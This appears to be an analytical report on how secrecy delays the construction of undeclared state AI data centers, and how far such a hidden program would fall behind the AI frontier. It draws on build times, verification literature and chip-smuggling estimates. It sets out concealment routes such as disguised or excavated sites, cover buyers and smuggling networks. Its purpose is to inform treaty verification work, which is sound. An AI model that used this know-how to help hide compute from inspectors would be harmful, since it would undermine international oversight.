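# Construction delays of secret AI data centers and the pace of frontier AI

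## What a hidden AI program is and what its delay is measured against

A hidden AI program is a state's effort to train advanced AI models in a data center that it has not declared to the other parties of an international agreement. No treaty currently requires states to declare such data centers, but researchers have studied since about 2023 how states could check one another if there were one. They repeatedly have to consider that a government might sign the treaty, let inspectors into its known data centers, and secretly build another.

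Building an AI data center in secret takes longer than building one openly, and the best AI systems improve in the meantime. How far a secret program falls behind matters to a state deciding whether to sign an AI agreement, because it affects how much a state could gain by cheating and how long the others have to catch it.

### Why a frontier model takes a large site

A modern AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running examples through the model and correcting the parameters after each batch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods guide from a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives the usual rule of thumb for language models: six times the number of parameters, times the number of training examples, times the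 number of passes over the data. The factor of six comes from two operations per parameter to run an example through the model and four to calculate the corrections. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies that Meta trained it on about 16 trillion word fragments.

Models at the frontier, meaning the most capable ones in existence at a given date, take more than that. If every person on Earth did one calculation per second, Epoch AI reckons, training one would take about 400 million years. (That works out at roughly 10²⁶ operations.)

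Developers do this work by running very large numbers of specialized chips at once. The common yardstick is NVIDIA's H100, which the company lists at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that frontier training generally doesn't use, so the usable peak is half as high, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The chip runs twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. Because other chips run at different speeds, analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI adds up the 8-bit speeds of all the AI chips at a site and divides the total by the 8-bit speed of one H100.

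Now take a site with 100,000 H100s that trains one model for 90 days. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose they reach 40% of their peak speed:

100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A single H100 would take almost 25,000 years to do the same job. With the overheads Epoch AI uses for servers and cooling, the site would draw around 170 megawatts at peak. At Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $5 billion to build and equip.

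The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with 3 × 10²⁶ in the example. The chip time is similar, at 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 and 216 million in the example, so most of the gap comes from how much work each chip does per hour. The example is cautious on this point because it uses the 16-bit speed, while most frontier runs, as far as Epoch AI can tell, now use 8-bit numbers. The Grok 4 figure is uncertain, since it depends largely on vague public statements by xAI.

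There seems to be no comparable estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, whose developers don't release the trained parameters. Epoch AI's table of large models lists none of them, and its research notes up to mid-November 2026 contain no larger figure. Many developers disclose so little that Epoch AI has to infer training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so the largest runs of 2026 probably used much more compute than Grok 4.

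The 100,000-chip site would have led the world a few years ago, but its capacity is also small compared with the frontier of late 2026. A hundred thousand H100s is about what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). By the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest known single data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million, and on the assumptions above it could perform nearly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days if its owner used the whole site for one run.

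The training run that uses the most compute does not always produce the best model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Training compute also covers only the final run and leaves out experiments and abandoned models, which use far more. Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up about 12% of research and development compute at the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its video models, and found a similar share at OpenAI. At that ratio, a program doing all its own research would need about eight times the compute of its final run. A program that copies known methods could presumably manage with less, though how much less is hard to say.

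### Declared and undeclared compute

States are unlikely to hold back their own AI work unless they can check that rivals do the same. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a deal that both sides would want is out of reach because neither can see what the other is doing. Like most of this literature, the report proposes tracking specialized AI chips, which are physical objects with a fairly narrow purpose. AI also needs data and algorithms, but these take up almost no physical space and are easy to copy. Electricity is easier to observe, but it has many other uses.

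*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) at the think tank RAND, divides verification according to what a state has declared. For declared compute, verifiers must establish that the owners ran the work they reported and that this work obeys the rules. For undeclared compute, they must establish that none exists on a scale that matters. This requires ruling out both unreported work on known machines and unreported clusters of chips, whether inside a known data center or standing alone elsewhere. The hidden programs discussed here use standalone clusters.

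These tasks are not equally hard. An inspector can visit a declared site and install measuring devices there, but no visit can show that the country has no other sites. Baker and colleagues also point out that a rational cheat will pick whichever route the verifiers cover worst, so a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If so, good monitoring of declared data centers makes hidden sites more important, because it leaves a cheat fewer other options.

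According to Harack and colleagues, satellite images and intelligence work can show the broad shape of another state's investment in computing and power, but they do not reliably reveal what the machines are computing. Epoch AI's database, which draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, gives a rough idea of how many data centers can be found from public sources. As of December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is missing because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and on the United States, not because it is secret. Intelligence agencies have better tools, but nobody has published a complete count, and without one it is difficult to notice that something is missing.

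Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to "large-scale" compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, but add that a limit in the hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. The 100,000-chip site is far above the first limit but would fall below the second. Harack and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to split training across several smaller data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, a hidden program may not occupy one big building.

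In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) name two violations that verifiers must be able to detect: unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers. They want detection to come before the cheating state gains a meaningful advantage. How early that is depends on how long the state needs to build its data center and on how good its first model is.

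### Schedule penalty and lag at opening

The schedule penalty is how much longer a hidden data center takes, from the decision to build until it operates, than an open build, which is a data center of the same capacity built without secrecy. The lag at opening is a separate quantity that compares AI models. It is the time from when the frontier reached the level of the hidden program's first model to when the program finished that model.

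Analysts already measure lags of this second sort. In October 2026, the best openly downloadable model on a cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a lag of four months in June for the most capable downloadable models overall. The measured lag therefore varies somewhat with the skill tested and the date chosen.

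An example with invented but plausible dates shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose that in January 2027 a state decides to build a site that can supply as much training compute as the frontier uses at that time. Building it openly would take two years, about what Epoch AI reports for the largest sites, and secrecy would add a year. Whether open or secret, the site would then need three months to train its first model.

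| | Open build | Hidden build |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Site opens | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| First model finished | April 2029 | April 2030 |
| Frontier had reached this level by | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Lag | 16 months | 24 months |

The schedule penalty is 12 months and the lag at opening is 24 months. A state that built in the open would still finish 16 months behind, because the leading companies already have sites under construction in January 2027 and are training on much bigger ones by the time the state's site opens. The extra year of secret construction adds only eight months to the lag, because the program's researchers can use that year to pick up better training methods, so their model starts from a higher level than it would have a year earlier.

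The dates in the frontier row are assumptions, and different rates of progress would change them. But even with other dates, if construction is delayed by 12 months, the resulting delay in AI will usually be shorter or longer than 12 months.

### What "competitive" means

Suppose the state in the example gets its model in April 2030. People who argue about hidden programs disagree about whether that model would be competitive, partly because they compare it with different things.

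If "competitive" means equal to the frontier, the hidden program is not competitive. Its model is two years behind, so a state that wanted military or commercial parity with the leaders does not have it. A race between great powers suggests this standard, and the lag when the data center opens directly measures how far the program falls short of it.

Someone worried about weapons or about loss of control may care much more about a fixed danger threshold, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. If the frontier crossed that threshold in 2027, the April 2030 model is above it too, despite being two years behind. The relevant measure is therefore the date on which the program reaches the threshold. Reaching it gets easier over time, because chips become faster and more plentiful and algorithms need less computing for the same result. Baker and colleagues conclude that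 preventing violations at a specific level of compute or capability is probably not viable indefinitely, and that verification would mainly provide time to prepare defenses. If a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP as a stand-in for some dangerous capability, the 100,000-chip site would pass the cap on its 29th day of training.

The remaining comparison is with what the agreement itself permits. An agreement might set a capability ceiling, the highest level of AI capability that its parties may develop. If the complying states had stopped at their level of January 2027, the hidden program would need only to exceed that fixed level, and its first model could be the most capable in the world despite the same 12-month schedule penalty. But the program's results in the table depend on three years of better methods, and under a ceiling fewer people elsewhere would be inventing them. The program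 might have to find them itself, with whatever computing power it had before the site opened.

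## How quickly AI data centers are built in the open

Estimating how much secrecy delays construction requires knowing how long an open build takes. Companies have built enough large AI data centers since 2023 to give a fair estimate, but published build times for the same site can differ by a year or more because sources use different start and end dates.

### From farmland to working chips

A company building a data center first needs land and electricity, and it tends to look for them together. According to The New York Times' *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, Amazon was talking to electrical utilities a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. An Indiana utility suggested farmland west of South Bend, near New Carlisle. More than a dozen Amazon employees had visited by the end of May 2023, and by early 2024 Amazon owned the land. It had spent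 about a year on the project before land clearing began.

Data centers are built in a fairly fixed order, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sets out. Workers clear the site, lay out the halls and pour the foundations, then put up the steel frame, roof and cladding. Next they install cooling equipment and substations. In the last stage, commissioning, engineers test everything and bring it up to load. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), notes that the chips are the most expensive part and usually arrive near the end.

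Many of these tasks overlap at a large site, as they did at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024, and the developer, Crusoe, began raising the first two buildings that September. Work on an on-site gas plant started in December and took 13 months, according to the energy research firm Cleanview, so the plant wasn't finished when the first building opened in September 2025. Oracle had begun delivering racks of chips in June, three months before the interior work was due to end. On opening day the second building was still under construction, the third had some of its chillers and the fourth had a roof.

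Some construction tasks can't overlap. The roof has to be on before the racks go in, and the chips need power before they can run. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, sets the earliest possible opening date. At Abilene, the critical path probably included constructing the first building rather than supplying power, because the site already had a 200 MW substation dating from 2022, which was enough for two buildings.

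### Measured times

Epoch AI also uses its database of satellite images and other records to date the construction of the largest American sites. It counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. It defines first operation as the first sign of live electrical load, or of a finished building with cooling and power equipment in place. By default, it assumes that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power is still missing. It also records when the whole facility can first draw one gigawatt.

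This method gives only approximate dates because low-resolution images arrive about every three days, clouds can block them, and sharp images are sporadic. Power is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity could be off by a factor of two, although they were within a factor of 1.5 wherever it could check them against other evidence.

The table uses Epoch AI's dates for five sites. Its megawatt figures cover only the computers. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, according to Epoch AI, so a site typically reaches one gigawatt in total when its computers can draw around 770 MW.

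| Site | First work on site | First operation | Time to first operation | Time to about 1 GW in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025 | October 2025 (239 MW) | 8 months | 16 months |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (398 MW) | 16 months | 25 months |
| OpenAI Stargate, Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (103 MW) | 16 months | 29 months |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | April 2023 | October 2025 (321 MW) | 30 months | not by November 2026 |
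| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 (369 MW) | 33 months | not by November 2026 |

In July 2026 Epoch AI put the median time from land clearing to one gigawatt at 2 to 2.5 years. Its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* used that figure to predict when another Texas site would open, then added a year, partly because delays are more common than speedups.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time to reach one gigawatt at 1 to 3.6 years, but the one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI also expected five sites to pass a gigawatt between January and July 2026. The later estimates in its *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* imply that Amazon's site was about two months late. Colossus 2 and Abilene were each about four months late. The Microsoft site near Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio had probably not reached a gigawatt by the end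 of November.

The two Microsoft sites look very slow partly because of the date from which construction is counted. Epoch AI saw land clearing in Wisconsin in July 2023, ten months before Microsoft announced the project. Counting from the announcement, Microsoft took 23 months to start the equipment and 25 to complete the building, which it described as ahead of schedule (Microsoft, 2026). Nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed.

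### How xAI opened a site in four months

The usual example of fast construction is Colossus, the Memphis data center where xAI trained Grok 3. Epoch AI says it took 122 days and that one to two years is more typical. The satellite record is roughly consistent with the 122-day figure. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work began on April 24, 2024, the first 35 MW of computers were running by August 11, and the site had 100,000 H100s on September 2, 131 days after work began.

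xAI skipped some of the slowest steps. It put the machines in a former Electrolux building, so nobody had to pour foundations or raise a frame. Electricity was a bigger problem. In July 2024 the local utility had an 8 MW substation next to the site and was planning a 150 MW one. Even in May 2025, as the Federation of American Scientists' study recounts, the grid was supplying only 150 MW. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the computers could already draw 278 MW in February.

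Much of the difference must have come from temporary gas turbines. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15, but aerial photographs showed 35 on site in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra ones, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits, and they don't regard Colossus as representative of other projects.

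The permanent power supply took much longer than four months. Satellite images showed workers still building a third substation in October 2025, and it did not appear connected until February 2026, almost 22 months after work began. The computers didn't reach their present capacity of 340 MW until July 2025, in month 15. Colossus is therefore good evidence of how fast a company can get 100,000 chips running in an existing building with temporary generators, but much weaker evidence of how fast one can build a data center from scratch.

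xAI used a similar approach at Colossus 2. It again started with an existing building, and it put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, as Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis credited the project with reaching 200 MW in six months, compared with around 15 months at sites built by firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, and thought a gigawatt possible three months later, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. By Epoch AI's dates the first stage took nearly eight months and the gigawatt came about eight months after that. It was still the fastest gigawatt in the table by a wide margin.

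### Announced dates

Company announcements are a poor guide to how quickly data centers are built. The Federation of American Scientists' study compared them with satellite images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, said that it had broken ground and that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Satellite images confirmed the groundbreaking. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that workers hadn't finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. By then Khazna had delayed the first phase to December 2026, so the project would take 26 months instead of about a year.

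The study includes the caveat that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the revised date puts the project's timeline close to the industry norm, which the study gives as 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Even well-funded projects can fall behind schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists financing, equipment purchases and local opposition as the main challenges for OpenAI's seven American sites.

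### Three ways to count

Much of the disagreement about build times comes from mixing up three durations.

The shortest interval is the time from groundbreaking to first operation, and even this varies by source. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months for Abilene's first two buildings, where thousands of people worked around the clock, because it counts from when the frames began to go up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give 13 months to the first 147 MW. Epoch AI counts from land clearing and gets 16 months. The gap is wider at New Carlisle. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI saw land clearing in February 2024 and estimates that those buildings opened in June 2025,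 about 16 months later.

Large sites take much longer to reach full capacity than to open their first building, because companies open them one building at a time. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had all eight buildings running about 29 months after groundbreaking. Amazon is still adding to New Carlisle, and Epoch AI expects the next group of buildings in 2028.

The schedule penalty is based on the time from decision to operation, which is the hardest interval to measure because companies plan in private. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) reports that the developer QTS unveiled the Atlanta project in August 2022. That was eight months before the first land clearing recorded in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and 38 months before first operation. New Carlisle took well over two years from Amazon's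 first talks with utilities to first operation.

This last duration includes time to power, the wait from a developer's first request for a grid connection until the utility can deliver the electricity. During that time the utility studies the load, plans upgrades, buys equipment and builds lines and substations. The average American wait is four years, according to a 2026 outlook from the property firm JLL cited in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). In 2022 the average was 12 to 18 months. For a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia, the wait is now seven years. Most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver large transformers, whereas the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build.

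The average four-year wait for grid power overlaps with construction, so adding it to the construction times above would overstate the total. The fastest builders also avoid much of the wait by choosing places with spare capacity or generating their own power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues sorted 20 American projects from Epoch AI's data by their main power source. Projects with on-site power took an average of 13 months to open their first phase, compared with 25 months for those that relied on the grid. The grid projects probably beat the four-year average because their developers had arranged power before announcing them.

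Phillips-Robins and colleagues then raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, because queues are growing and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. They averaged the two to get an estimate of 24 months for a 100 MW data center in the United States. For the same size of data center elsewhere, they estimated 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (before any delays from the war in Iran), 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. All of these figures run to first operation and exclude early planning and land permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assumed it would take another year to get the full 100 MW running.

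### Lead times by size of investment

Epoch AI has also estimated how a developer's lead time grows with the money it invests in compute. Lead time is the wait between planning a new AI model and deploying it, and each row gives the wait caused by a particular constraint.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
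| Constructing a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Constructing a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year, though it says the effect could be as small as four months. The measured build times fit the table reasonably well. A gigawatt site costs somewhat more than $30 billion, and the median build time of 2 to 2.5 years falls within the table's range for very large data centers. Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion and took at least eight months less than the low end of that range.

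The last two rows of the table hardly affect a company that can order chips from an existing manufacturer, but they could matter a great deal to a state that can't, because a new chip factory takes longer to build than any data center in the table of sites.

### Build times in China

American sites might be a poor guide to other countries. The best-documented Chinese case is Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which Ben Cottier of Epoch AI examined in a November 2026 report. He estimated that it had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

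Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a timeline that starts with land clearing in October 2023. The first AI building was running 20 months later, in June 2025, but had a capacity of only 42 MW. A second building opened in May 2026 and a third in August, which brought the site to 170 MW after 34 months. Abilene reached a similar size in about 19 months.

On average, Huawei took about two years from starting a building's shell to running it at close to full capacity. Epoch AI estimates 550 days, or about 18 months, for a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus. These times are longer than the best American ones but consistent with ordinary commercial practice.

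The delay at Horinger seems to come late in construction. One building was structurally complete in February 2025, except for several cooling towers, but didn't open until May 2026. In the United States, a data center usually opens about five months after its roof is complete. A shortage of chips might explain the difference, but slow installation of cooling equipment would look much the same from above. Huawei also gets less computing from its electricity. Horinger's 170 MW supports about 81,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus had 100,000 on 139 MW in 2024.

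### A baseline for comparison

The table below gives a rough baseline drawn from these figures. Its last row adds six to twelve months for finding a site and arranging power. That estimate is the least certain part of the baseline because it is based on only two projects, New Carlisle and Atlanta.

| | About 100 MW | About 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest case, from first work on site | 4 months | 16 months |
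| Typical, from first work on site | 1.5–2.5 years | 2–2.5 years |
| Typical, from the decision to build | 2–3.5 years | 2.5–3.5 years |

In the earlier example of a state that decides in January 2027, the open build took two years, which now looks like the fast end of the range. A Chinese project of around 100 MW would probably fall near the slow end if Horinger is typical.

A site ten times as large takes only slightly longer because a gigawatt campus is mostly a set of similar buildings that crews put up in parallel, and because the companies that build at that scale are the most willing to pay for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A government that builds in the open without this financial pressure might well take longer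 than the times in the table.

Several of the things that make commercial builds fast depend on openness:

- A company can approach many utilities and landowners and pick the site with the earliest power.
- It can bring thousands of workers to one place and run shifts around the clock.
- It can order chips, turbines and transformers on the world market and pay extra for early delivery.
- It can divide the work among specialists and raise money from outsiders. At Abilene Crusoe built the halls, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.
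- It can open one building and keep adding others next to it for years.

Secrecy restricts all of these to some degree, but it restricts other advantages less. xAI saved months by reusing a building and running turbines before it had the permits. A government can similarly avoid permit delays by exempting itself from its own rules.

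## Where secrecy adds months to construction

Secrecy can slow almost every task in a data center project, but many of those delays don't postpone the opening, because only delays on the critical path do. If chips arrive four months late at a building that still needs five more months of work, the site still opens on the same date.

The table gives an invented example for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which needs roughly 150 MW. It compares an open build with one disguised as ordinary industry and one hidden in halls dug out of rock. The open build takes 27 months from the decision to build, which is toward the fast end of the typical range for a site of this size.

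| Task (durations in months) | Can start after | Open build | Disguised building | Dug site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and design the site | the decision | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Put up the building, or dig and line the halls | site and design | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Install cooling and electrical equipment | building or halls | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Supply power | site and design | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Collect the chips | the decision | 12 | 24 | 24 |
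| Install the chips and test everything | all other tasks | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Months from decision to opening** | | **27** | **32** | **48** |

The open build's critical path runs through the building and takes 6 + 12 + 6 + 3 = 27 months. Power is ready in month 22, two months before it is needed.

The tasks for the disguised building take 21 more months in total than those for the open build, but the site opens only 5 months later. Collecting the chips adds 12 of those 21 months, but this doesn't delay the opening because the last chips arrive in month 24 and the building isn't ready for them until month 28. At the dug site, the tasks take 41 more months in total than in the open build, and the site opens 21 months later.

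A long enough delay can use up the spare time, though. Suppose power takes another year at both hidden sites, which is quite possible because large transformers take two to four years to arrive. The disguised building has no spare time for its power supply, so it opens 12 months later. The dug site opens only 2 months later, because crews are still working underground for most of that year.

### Digging

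Digging time follows from a simple relation:

digging time = volume of rock ÷ (volume removed per face per day × number of faces)

A face is a surface where a crew or machine is cutting into the rock. The British machine that bored the Channel Tunnel's undersea service tunnel covered about 22 kilometers in the three years to December 1990, or about 20 meters a day. The service tunnel is roughly 5 meters wide, so the machine removed nearly 400 cubic meters of rock a day.

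Suppose the halls need 3 hectares of floor and are 10 meters high, so that 300,000 cubic meters must be dug out. At 400 cubic meters a day per face, digging from one face would take 750 days, or about 25 months. Two faces would take about 12 months and four about 6. The dug site in the table has two faces and takes 24 months: 2 for a kilometer-long access tunnel, 12 for the halls, and 10 to line, drain and ventilate them.

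The volume and the rate are both rough estimates. Crews usually blast large halls instead of boring them. Blasting advances more slowly but across a much wider face, and bad rock can slow any method. The number of faces excavated at once probably matters most. Each face needs its own crew and equipment, and a secret project has fewer of both.

Size also adds much more construction time underground than in the open, where a gigawatt campus takes only slightly longer to build than a 100 MW data center. A gigawatt of computers would need about seven times the volume in the example, and excavating it from two faces would take almost seven years. A state could dig from more faces, but it would then need many more workers it trusts.

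### Power, parts and workers

A hidden site that can't ask a utility for 150 MW needs its own power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts, but calls this "non-trivial" and doesn't estimate how long it would take. The gas plant at Abilene was built openly in 13 months, so the 20 and 24 months in the table allow for a moderate delay.

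More efficient chips would make this easier. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, chips two years newer would need about 40% of the power for the same computing capacity.

Baker and colleagues point out that data centers use many specialized components besides chips, and that suppliers keep records of who bought them. A program that spreads its purchases over several cover buyers places more, smaller orders, so it can't easily offer a supplier a large contract in return for early delivery.

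A data center can't be finished until its last essential part arrives. If a project depends on 10 deliveries and each independently has a 90% chance of being on time, the chance that all are on time is only 35%. With 30 deliveries, it is 4%. Companies that build openly have the same problem, but they can switch suppliers or buy replacements more freely.

A smaller workforce takes longer to build a data center. If installing the cooling and electrical equipment takes 6,000 worker-months, 1,000 workers finish in 6 months and 600 finish in 10, as at the dug site in the table. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin employed nearly 10,000 construction workers over its life, and a government would struggle to vet that many people for a secret project.

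A small workforce can also force a project to do tasks one after another. Suppose the disguised building has one team of trusted engineers who can't start on the power supply until the building is up in month 20. Power is then ready in month 40 instead of month 28, and the site opens in month 44. The delay from secrecy rises from 5 months to 17, even though no task takes longer.

### Collecting the chips

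If a program needs N chips and obtains r of them a month, collecting them takes N/r months. The best evidence about r comes from chip smuggling to China, where the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips since October 2022.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up publicly alleged cases, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each. The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

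Other estimates vary widely:

- The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000 chips.
- SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. This could mean up to 1.5 million chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, although the conversion depends on the models involved.
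- Trade records show a gap as well. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

Nvidia calls smuggling a "drop in the bucket" and puts it at less than half of one percent, in a statement in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. It isn't clear what the percentage refers to. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Half of one percent of that total would be about 100,000 chips, enough to fill the site in the example.

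Epoch AI's median estimates for the whole black market are 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, or about 13,000 and 40,000 a month. A program that received all of these chips would have its 100,000 in less than eight months at the 2024 rate and in about eleven weeks at the 2025 rate. However, many customers compete for them, so individual supply networks are a better guide.

The largest chip diversion case to reach court involves servers from a manufacturer widely believed to be Super Micro. The US Department of Justice says a front company bought about $2.5 billion of them between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they amount to 141,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that between half and all of them, by value, went to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of servers went there in a few weeks in April and May 2025. A contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026, according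 to NDTV Profit's *Super Micro Contractor Pleads Guilty In $2.5 Billion AI Chip Diversion Case*. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty.

Most networks are probably much smaller. A Californian businessman arrested the same month allegedly shipped more than $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. One of his orders was for 27 servers, for a total of $7.6 million. At that price, and with the usual eight chips per server, he would have shipped about 8,500 chips.

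| Supply | H100-equivalents a month | Time to collect 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All smuggling to China, 2025 | 40,000 | 2.5 months |
| All smuggling to China, 2024 | 13,000 | 7.5 months |
| One-tenth of the 2025 total | 4,000 | 25 months |
| The alleged Super Micro network | 3,000–6,000 | 17–34 months |
| The alleged Californian network | 350 | over 20 years |

The 24 months in the example therefore depend on the program having either one very large network or about a tenth of the 2025 market. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, suggests that a single buyer can get chips at about this rate. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, or roughly 4,000 a month, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Nvidia initially couldn't find about 50,000 of them, but later said it had found substantially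 all. Megaspeed denies smuggling. US prosecutors are still investigating, although officials say they may not bring charges, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*.

Smuggling chips past export controls may be easier than hiding them from treaty inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that verifiers could track every new chip from the factory, because so few companies make AI chips and the equipment for producing them. If they are right, r could fall close to zero after an agreement takes effect. A program would then depend mainly on undeclared chips the state already had. If the state starts with S such chips, collecting the rest would take (N − S)/r, or no time if S is at least N.

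Either way, the data center opens with old chips. If the program for the disguised building collects chips over 24 months and receives the last ones in month 28, the first ones will be 28 months old on opening day. With efficiency improving 1.6-fold a year, a new chip would by then do about three times as much work per watt. The program could start collecting immediately as insurance against shortages, but its oldest chips would then be 32 months old at opening, or four years old at the dug site.

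Waiting also lets a program buy more powerful chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of chips smuggled rose by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing capacity tripled because smugglers moved to newer models. A program that buys early uses up money and contacts that it could have used later to get better chips.

### Underwater sites

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model with 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed pods on the seabed. It estimates that the site would draw 150 to 200 MW and need 75 to 100 pods. Power and cooling are the easy part, because undersea cables already carry gigawatts and the pods would sit in cold water.

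The main obstacle to putting these data centers underwater is repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would have a fault every half hour. Technicians on land can reseat a cable or swap a part, but in current underwater designs they can't repair anything until a ship lifts the whole pod.

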